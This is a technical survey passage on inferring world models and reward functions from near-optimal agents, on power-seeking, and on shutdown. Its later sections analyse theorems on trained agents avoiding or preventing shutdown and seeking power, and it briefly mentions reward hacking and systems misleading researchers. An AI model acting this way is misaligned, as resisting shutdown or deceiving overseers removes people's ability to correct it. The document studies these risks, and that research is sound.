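A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, each to be achieved immediately, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine in ten steps or by finding an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

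### Questions that reveal a probability

Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot has two ways to achieve its goal. It can flash a green light and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or flash a red light and then have it open more than k times. The lights don't affect the door, but the first flash commits the robot to one alternative. A perfect robot picks the more likely alternative. The median number of openings is 35, so it flashes red for every k up to 34 and green from 35 on. Dividing the k at which it switches to green by 50 gives the door's probability of opening, 0.7.

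A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other. For this door, no value of k makes the two likelihoods that close, so the robot must answer every question as a perfect robot would. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 can answer wrongly only when k is between 31 and 38. Its first green flash then comes between 31 and 39, so the estimate is between 0.62 and 0.78.

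For a transition with probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty pushes require a depth of 101, because each push adds two sub-goals and the opening flash adds one. For P = 0.5, the bound is then about 0.071 if δ is 0, 0.075 if δ is 0.1 and 0.22 if δ is 0.9.

The bound stays above zero even for a perfect agent (δ = 0), where it restates the fact that the median number of openings lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The paper also gives an asymptotic form for small δ and large n, in which the error has one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n. For a perfect agent, the general bound shrinks as 1/√n and the asymptotic one as 1/n.

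Both are correct, but the general bound is looser because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The median is within one opening of the mean, so a perfect robot's answers about 50 pushes give an error of at most 0.02, well below 0.071. The asymptotic formula implies that raising δ from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.004 to the error. Some error remains even at δ = 0, because answers about 50 pushes can only distinguish probabilities in steps of about 0.02.

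### Depth matters more than perfection

For any fixed failure rate δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the goal depth n grows, but lowering δ to zero at a fixed n doesn't eliminate the error. The general bound on the error is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1,001 as for a perfect agent on goals of depth 101.

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if a perfect agent pursues goals only for the next step, its choices are consistent with any probability between 0 and 1 for any one transition. This is because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities were.

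Such choices still carry some information. If a perfect robot that wants the door open pushes rather than pulls it, pushing must work at least as often as pulling, but we can't tell how often either works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures the information in an optimal policy for a single reward as the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. That is about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

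Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot indefinitely keep the same failure rate as goals get deeper if it follows a deterministic rule based only on the goal and its current state. For any δ below 1, the agent fails more often than δ allows on some deep enough goal.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck for good before each push. Over N pushes, it succeeds at most 0.99ᴺ times as often as the best agent, so 1 − δ shrinks exponentially while N grows only linearly. For P = 0.5, the theorem's error bound is tightest at about 100 pushes, where it is 0.083, and it loosens after that. The robot may still flash the right light every time, and because the estimate depends only on that first choice, it can stay accurate after the bound has become useless.

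### Agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem gave no guarantee for them.

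The recovered models were still fairly accurate. With the depth setting at 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Across agents, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall was at most 4%.

Asking the same agent about deeper goals helped much less. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at a depth setting of 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned. At the deepest setting, 20 times as much experience cut the error by a factor of five, close to the factor of about 4.5 expected from sampling error alone.

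These agents planned with an explicit learned model, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure can find a model known to exist. Agents built without an explicit model would be a harder test.

Neither the theorem nor the experiment offers much assurance about rare events. Suppose the door traps someone's hand once in 1,000 pushes. If a perfect robot has to bet on whether 50 pushes will cause any accidents, it will always bet that they won't, just as it would if accidents were impossible. It will bet on at least one accident only when the number of pushes reaches 693, which requires a goal of depth 1,387. For a one-in-a-million accident, the depth would have to be about 1.4 million. An average error of 0.031 could also be consistent with complete ignorance of such accidents.

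### Causal models from agents that adapt

An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that makes a single decision and knows what has changed in its environment, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain drug. The allowed changes set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a fixed rule, and can be combined at random. If the agent decides optimally after every such change, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff.

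The argument relies mainly on the random combinations of changes. Suppose that treating a patient is better than not treating by 3 units after one change, and worse by 1 unit after another. If the first change happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise, treatment is the better choice when q is above 1/4. A perfect doctor switches at exactly 1/4, which reveals the ratio of the two effects. A doctor who may lose up to 0.04 units per decision, compared with the best choice, can switch anywhere between 0.24 and 0.26. Enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model.

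If the agent's regret is at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ when δ is small, so the result degrades smoothly in the full sense. The theorem about goals leaves some error even at δ = 0, because pushes come in whole numbers whereas q can take any value. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a causal model with a small error ε is enough to make decisions with regret proportional to ε.

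The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can handle changes to every variable in the environment. The recovered model can also omit weak causal links when δ is above zero. The theorem doesn't cover decisions that affect the outcome by changing the environment, such as pushing a door, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to them.

An agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging environment needs to know less than one that must adapt to changes in its environment. For example, it may have to know how often a fire and an alarm occur together, but not which causes the other.

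### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but requires δ to be below 1/2. A robot that picks its light by tossing a fair coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices give no information about the door. The table shows the guaranteed error for P = 0.5 and 50 pushes.

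| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.271 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | no guarantee |

Cifuentes also shows that the result still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. This is because the goals set no time limit. After its first choice, the robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door 50 times. It can even achieve its goal without knowing that it has. But this version still defines goals by the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

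Simpler questions are also enough. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on the door opening three times in a row than on it staying shut once, but would rather bet on it staying shut once than on it opening four times in a row. The probability p that it opens must then satisfy p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, so p is between 0.682 and 0.725. Cifuentes uses questions like these to get an error proportional to (log n)/n. Each goal has only two alternatives, while the original goals can have exponentially many.

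Lu and colleagues instead require competence only on goals that depend on one particular transition. Their bound on the error for that transition is

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.005 if δ is 0 and 0.037 if δ is 0.1. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so Richens and colleagues' general bound is tighter for deep enough goals.

An auditor can certify a transition this way only if they already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can identify where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but it can't discover facts the auditor doesn't know. Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a maze with 625 cells. It could reliably fetch a key and open a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

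### Competence on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case shortfall with an average. The agent may choose at random and fail completely on some goals, as long as its average shortfall δ̄ over the either-or questions is small. For N pushes, one version of the bound on the average error is about 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/N. Changing a parameter in the proof can bring the multiplier of δ̄ close to 1 but not below it, so with an average shortfall of 4%, the bound stays above 0.04 however deep the goals are.

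This limit is real. Suppose the robot is perfect except with one door, where it always flashes green. If that door opens 70% of the time, the robot is badly wrong for about 70% of the values of k, and the estimated probability that the door opens is 0 instead of 0.7. So the robot's average shortfall is about equal to the error in the estimate for that door.

If some of the state is hidden, even perfect answers to simple bets don't fully reveal an agent's probabilities. An agent betting on whether something will happen will bet the same way whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds lotteries with known chances of winning, which reveal the agent's probabilities much as de Finetti's betting prices do. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, but it can reach 0.15 if the average shortfall is 1%. The bound goes to zero as the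 shortfall does and the number of lotteries grows, but it shrinks only with the square root of the shortfall.

The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a corridor looks the same whether or not the robot has locked the door at the far end, but the door has a 25% chance of opening in one case and 75% in the other. A robot that doesn't remember whether it locked the door must fall at least a third short of the best possible performance, averaged over the two cases.

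Even exact transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened under a different action. If pushing and pulling each open a door half the time, we can't tell from those probabilities whether a door that opened when pushed would also have opened if pulled.

### A model in the policy or a model in use

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem, so the theorem is weak evidence that controllers need models. The newer results avoid this problem because no constant answer can be right for every value of k. The harder objection is that an observer may be able to recover information from a policy even if the agent doesn't use that information as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*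 (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

The objection is correct about the questions used in the proof. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 50 questions about each require 100,000 yes-or-no answers, which fit in a table of about 12 kilobytes. By Cifuentes's argument, a robot that looked up its first move in this table and then wandered at random would achieve all these goals as often as any agent could. An observer could recover every transition probability to within about 0.02, even though the robot never planned anything.

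An agent that must be competent at every goal up to depth n can't rely on a lookup table, because the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. It needs a much more compact way to produce its answers, and planning with a model is the obvious candidate. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove the agent works this way.

Whether the agent uses the model matters for predicting what the agent will do after the environment changes, but not for learning how the environment works. If someone oils the door and it opens on 80% of pushes instead of 70%, a robot that plans with a model can update one probability and change all its related choices. The robot with the table will keep giving wrong answers for k from 35 to 39 until someone corrects each entry.

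To test whether an agent uses a model of the world, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe work by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers changed the language model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This is good evidence that the language model used the representation, although the researchers changed a representation of the current position, not a model of how actions change it.

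Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false, with the same error bound. But this assumes that the agent has a model and plans with it fairly well. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. If a robot always bets that a door will stay shut, we can't tell from its bets alone whether it believes the door never opens or knows better and chooses badly.

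## Inferring goals from behaviour that is almost optimal

A robot's bad bets may come from a false belief or a poor decision, and a similar ambiguity arises when we try to infer its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to use an agent's behaviour to recover its reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent might take. It resembles revealed preference, but for decisions made over time. Since behaviour alone implies nothing about goals, the method needs a behavioural model, a rule that predicts what an agent with a given reward function would do. It then looks for a reward function whose predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

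The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes the best action, but such an agent reveals little. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks the same action every time. It may value only that action, or it may value all actions equally. If all we know is that an agent's average regret per round goes to zero, we can't be sure of learning more than its best action in each situation, though that is easy to learn. For example, with one situation and rewards between 0 and 1, someone who copies the agent's previous action each round earns at most one unit less in total than the agent.

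Most methods therefore assume that the agent makes mistakes and that worse mistakes are rarer. In the exponential model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value, including future rewards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. We then learn about the agent's other preferences entirely from its mistakes.

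### Nearly certain choices

With two options and β = 1, an agent that picks the better one with probability p must value it ln(p/(1 − p)) units more than the other. If it picks tea over coffee 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6 units, and if it picks tea 99.99% of the time, the gap is 9.2 units. This change of just under one percentage point doubles the inferred gap, whereas a change from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04 units.

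A hundred choices may not be enough to tell these two agents apart, because the first has a 37% chance of picking tea all hundred times and the second has a 99% chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the exponential model, the error in the inferred rewards is at most 2/(βκ) times the error in the choice frequencies, where κ is the frequency of the rarest action. This guarantee is weaker for agents closer to optimal, because they take their rarest action less often. With β = 1 and frequencies wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the bound is 0.2 units if κ is 1% and 2 units if κ is 0.1%.

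The size of the gap matters once there is a third option. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study the Bradley–Terry model, a version of the exponential model for pairs that developers often use to train language models on human preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 99% of the time, and B to C only 2% of the time. The model multiplies the odds, 99 and 2/98, and predicts that people prefer A to C about 67% of the time. If training leaves the first figure at 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%, and if training leaves it at 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the higher figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

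Xu and Kankanhalli then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The training data favoured the first animal over the second 99% of the time, varied the preference between the second and third, and never compared the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data moved some learned preferences from near 0 to near 1, although not always where the formula predicted. Collecting rankings of three or more options should reduce the problem, but costs more.

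### A slightly wrong model of a person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the error in a behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a person's real behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of her choice and the model's probability for it. They prove that when actions are continuous, no divergence above zero is small enough to guarantee a good inference. For any model, any set of observed choices and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, yet the squared error in her inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

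Their example works like a dial that runs from 0 to 1. A woman wants a low setting, but settings within about 10⁻¹⁵ of the top attract her so strongly that each is a billion times likelier than the model predicts. This range is so narrow that she picks a setting in it less than once in a million tries, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But if the only recorded choice is in this range, the researcher will conclude that she wants the dial turned up. Such a setting is her most likely choice in the theorem's sense, which is the choice with the highest probability density. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

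The positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameter θ, curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. As θ increases, an action's probability can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't rise again. If D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person meets, the expected squared error in θ is at most 2D/c.

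With unlimited data, the proof is short. The inferred parameter maximises the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's choices. Because of the curvature, moving from there to the true parameter lowers this average by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two. The drop is also at most D, because the average at the true parameter is only D below the average under her own choice probabilities, which is the highest any model can reach.

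The degradation is smooth, but the constant can be very large. In the tea example, the curvature is p(1 − p). The multiplier 2/c is about 200 if the gap can be as large as 4.6 units, and about 20,000 if it can be 9.2 units. With no limit on the gap, no positive c works. The assumption can also fail in simple environments. In a 3 × 3 grid example from Hong and colleagues, going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

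They also tested more natural errors. In three small grid worlds, an agent could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Simulated people either underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future, and the inference method didn't account for either error. In the video game Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small differences in behaviour came with small errors in the inferred reward.

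Finally, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate their pooled play, then inferred the pad's position with models that mixed this program with near-optimal play. The error shrank as the imitation program's share of the mixture grew. This is encouraging, but each change moved the model straight toward the truth, and a researcher who doesn't know the truth can't ensure that. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so few of the ambiguities that arise when inferring a whole reward function could occur.

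### When two reward functions are close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance to measure the error in the reward. This distance can be large when no decision changes, as when every reward is multiplied by 1,000, and tiny when a decision is reversed, as can happen when a reward changes from 0.001 to −0.001.

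Their own distance ignores everything that can't affect how a reward function ranks policies, including its overall scale, rewards that a later loss exactly cancels, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. They scale what remains of each reward function to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between the two. The result is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward function when the other is correct is small if and only if this distance is small.

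By this measure, gaps of 4.6 and 9.2 units between tea and coffee are equivalent. The difficult cases are near indifference. If one agent picks tea 50.01% of the time and another picks it 49.99% of the time, the first prefers tea and the second prefers coffee, so their reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1 even though they behave almost identically.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every behavioural model whose choice probabilities change continuously with the rewards, including the exponential model. No such model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the change in behaviour. Fixing the overall size of the reward function doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from rewards and losses that cancel.

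But it does help to keep the size of the part that affects the ranking between two fixed positive limits. The compactness argument behind Anderson's theorem then applies to the exponential model, so for any distance we choose, a small enough change in behaviour keeps the inferred goal within that distance of the true one. For example, if an agent values its favourite drink at least one unit more than the other, it picks that drink at least 73% of the time. If that share changes by a few percentage points, we can still tell which drink it prefers.

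Skalse and Abate also show that an incorrect exponential model always yields a reward function within ε of the truth if and only if each person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. Any error in β is therefore harmless, because it only rescales the rewards, but a slight habit that looks like a different preference can do a lot of harm.

Reward functions with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently, so the model of exact optimality can't meet their standard for small ε, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. The exponential model tolerates much more misspecification if we need only the best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) had shown that this model still finds the best policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

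### A slightly wrong discount rate

The 2023 paper also suggested that a slightly wrong discount rate would presumably lead to similar policies. The 2024 paper proves that this isn't guaranteed. If the assumed rate differs at all from the true one, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in environments where actions have no effect.

Suppose Dana values a reward tomorrow at 99% of the same reward today, while a researcher assumes 98%. One route home gives her 99 extra units of reward today but takes away 100 tomorrow. To Dana, this combination is worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, so she behaves the same whether or not her reward function includes it. At the researcher's rate, it is worth 99 − 0.98 × 100 = 1. If both amounts are a million times larger, the combination is worth a million units at the researcher's rate and can outweigh everything else, but it still has no effect on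 Dana's behaviour.

A similar theorem covers mistakes about how actions work. Suppose an attempt to step right on a slippery floor is equally likely to end straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function assigns 1 to each outcome. Another assigns −1 to the straight step and 2 to each diagonal one. Both average 1, so nobody can distinguish them by watching someone on that floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right has a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

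Hong and colleagues, by contrast, bound the effect of a wrong discount rate by a multiple of the error in the rate. Their result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's because Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one reward function fits best. If Dana's package can't involve a loss of more than 10 units, an error of 0.01 in the rate changes its value by at most 0.1. Still, their bound can be too loose to rule out much. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of up to 500.

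Watching the same person in different environments removes much of this ambiguity, since one reward function then has to explain her behaviour in all of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Its method picks the environment in which the next demonstration would be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method's guarantees limit how much a policy trained on the inferred reward would lose, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the demonstrator isn't quite optimal in the way the method assumes, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

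### Chosen errors and typical ones

Skalse and Abate count it as a failure if the inference goes wrong for even one possible reward function. This is the right standard if something is searching for failures, but it is too strict if a person's errors are unrelated to the inference method. They also describe a more forgiving version. If there is a 95% chance that the true reward function is simple, the method looks for simple ones first, and the model is robust among them, then the inference is accurate with at least 95% probability. A reward function with a million-unit package of cancelling rewards probably wouldn't count as simple.

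A trained system's errors are unlikely to resemble those of the woman with the dial, because nothing in ordinary training would put errors exactly where a researcher will look. They are also unlikely to be random noise. As earlier sections described, language models often repeat the same inconsistent answer, and most of those that Buchanan and Foster tested favoured one letter when the two options were identical. If such a model picks option A 99% of the time, a researcher who always lists tea as option A will conclude that the model values tea 4.6 units more than coffee, and more data of the same kind will only make the researcher more confident.

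The worst case matters if a system can predict how researchers will interpret its behaviour and has a reason to mislead them. It also matters when another system optimises the inferred reward, because optimisation favours actions that the inferred reward overrates. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small errors in a reward function, so they can't bound the resulting loss without knowing which environment the function will be used in.

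A good fit doesn't show that the errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate point out that any agent that takes every action with positive probability behaves exactly as the exponential model predicts for some reward function. This includes a language model that gives every token a positive probability. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the exponential model to split the log-probability of each token into a reward and a term that mostly cancels over the whole text. This split is possible whether or not the language model is pursuing a goal, and any systematic error becomes part of the reward.

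Researchers can get better evidence by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, or by testing whether a reward inferred in one environment predicts choices in another. They can also train a system on a known reward and try to recover that reward from its behaviour, as Buchanan and Foster did on a small scale with risk aversion.

If the errors follow a known pattern, researchers can build it into the behavioural model. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which inference was more accurate with an irrational demonstrator than with an optimal one when the type of irrationality was known. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a reward function and a behavioural model from one set of data.

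An inferred objective that appears under only one model of the chooser's behaviour may come from errors in that model. This matters for audits of language models. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objectives of language models trained on human feedback and to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Such audits have been rare. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using models of human cognition to check how far learned rewards depend on assumptions about the chooser.

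## Power-seeking and shutdown in near-optimal agents

We may be able to predict what agents with most goals would do even when we can't work out what a particular agent wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which each state has a reward and actions lead from state to state with fixed probabilities. Roughly, if the outcomes that one action leads to include a relabelled copy of those another leads to, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

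Suppose a robot can go left into a room where it is switched off for good, or right into a corridor that leads to three other rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. It is scored only on its long-run average reward, so all that matters is where it ends up. If the rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. The off room has the highest reward in six of these, so an optimal robot avoids being switched off in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases.

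Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average future reward an optimal agent could earn from it across many reward functions. If each room's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the off room has a power of 1/2 and the corridor 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power in this sense needn't involve any influence over people. The move toward more power also isn't always the best one. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first move is a detour for most goals and is optimal only a third of the time.

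The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single off state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With five such rooms on the left and three ordinary rooms on the right, the best room is on the left in five eighths of the orderings. If a sensible agent would value all five about the same as being off, as Thorstad suspects, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will choose.

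### Agents that are not optimal

The robot theorem assumes an idealised agent that is exactly optimal. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, which is an assumption about where goals come from.

Relaxing optimality weakens the result only slightly on average. Suppose the rewards are again drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the robot may settle for any room within ε of the best. In the worst case, it picks the off room whenever it is allowed to, which happens with probability 1/4 + ε − ε⁴/4. If ε is 0.01, it avoids the off room for 74% of reward functions, compared with 75% for an optimal robot. But the result can fail completely for a particular set of rewards. If the rewards are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the robot may pick the off room in all 24 orderings because, as with the treaty, a nearly optimal payoff doesn't determine the action.

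*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, rearranging the parameter can make it favour the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameter settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the robot's case, the off room's reward can be swapped with the reward of any of the other three rooms, so each of the six orderings that favour the off room has three counterparts that don't, which accounts for all 18 of the remaining orderings.

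This covers agents that follow the exponential model, agents that pick at random among options that are good enough, and even agents that always pick the worst option, since the off room is the worst in only six of the 24 orderings. Noise can strengthen the tendency to avoid the off room. With rewards of 1 to 4 and β = 1, an agent that follows the exponential model picks the off room 64% of the time when it has the highest reward. With more noise (β = 0.1), the agent does so only 29% of the time, so it is more likely to pick one of the other three rooms in all 24 orderings.

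However, this assumes that the noise affects the choice of final room. A robot that tossed a coin at the fork would be switched off half the time. Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction when they contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. A trained system's errors may be of either kind, so we can't tell from its error rate alone whether the tendency survives.

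A learning algorithm also needs some competence to be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions considered, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli argue that Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be redirected. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, which would make the theorem more relevant as systems improve.

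They also conjecture that if a sequence of decision procedures converges to one with this tendency, then under mild conditions every procedure after some finite point has it too. The robot with tiny rewards shows why some condition is necessary. A procedure whose error after t steps is 1/t eventually gets any particular reward function right, but at every t it can still get some reward functions wrong because their rewards differ by less than 1/t.

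### Goals that come from training

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't draw reward functions at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so those rewards can still be swapped.

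Suppose a warehouse robot can shut down or go to any of nine rooms that it can keep returning to. If shutdown is best under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of any one of the rooms makes shutdown worse than going to that room, because the robot receives the shutdown reward only once but receives the room's reward on every visit. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has nine counterparts that don't, so the robot avoids shutdown under at least 90% of the reward functions. With n such rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

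The proof assumes that the robot learns a goal, pursues it optimally, and cares enough about the future for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the robot can't get back to any state it visited in training. The most disputed assumption is that all goals compatible with training are equally likely.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that training doesn't work this way. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, because it has learned about theft in general. Similarly, an agent may learn to honour shutdown requests even in situations it has never met.

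The count also extends to uneven draws. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown up to w times as likely as each of its n counterparts, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + w). With nine rooms, this guarantee falls from 90% when w is 1 to 47% when w is 10 and 8% when w is 100. The guarantee therefore weakens smoothly as the draw becomes less even, but it is of little use without an estimate of w.

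Training could also favour the wrong goals. Krakovna and Kramar cite agents trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. The agents had learned something simple that fitted their training. This supports Thorstad's claim that goals aren't drawn at random, but it doesn't show that the draw favours shutdown.

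*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) avoids some of the special features of these models by allowing any finite decision tree and any utility function over its final outcomes. The utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing more about its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney's analysis still assumes that agents maximise expected utility exactly.

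Thorstad discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley that applies to an agent with known preferences, so it doesn't require drawing preferences at random. The agent can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under six conditions, if it even slightly prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. A near-optimal agent may leave the button alone if its preference is weak enough. For example, if interfering cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, an agent that tolerates losses of up to 0.01 may decline to interfere only if it values staying on at most 0.025 more than being shut down.

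One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the shutdown button as such. Thorstad replies that a person's request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would mind defying that request. The theorem doesn't settle whether trained agents would mind, which is an empirical question.

### Whether reliable shutdown survives a small change

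In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start from the opposite case, an agent that reliably shuts down in one environment, and ask whether it will still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave.

The first setting covers every near-optimal policy for a known reward function. Suppose an agent can wait or shut down, shutting down gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduces this reward by 1%. A policy that shuts down with probability p at each step has an expected reward of p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)). To stay within 0.1 of the optimum, p must be at least about 8.3%, so every such policy takes at most about 12 steps on average to shut down.

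Gunter and colleagues compare environments using a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance measures the difference between the probabilities of the next states. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its closest match in the other.

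Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that, for some δ, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in any environment less than δ away reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided the new environment has no other state within √δ of a shutdown state. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can break stability. When the theorem applies, choosing a small enough δ brings the new bounds as close to N and ε as we like. But like Anderson's theorem, it proves only that a suitable δ exists and gives no estimate of its size.

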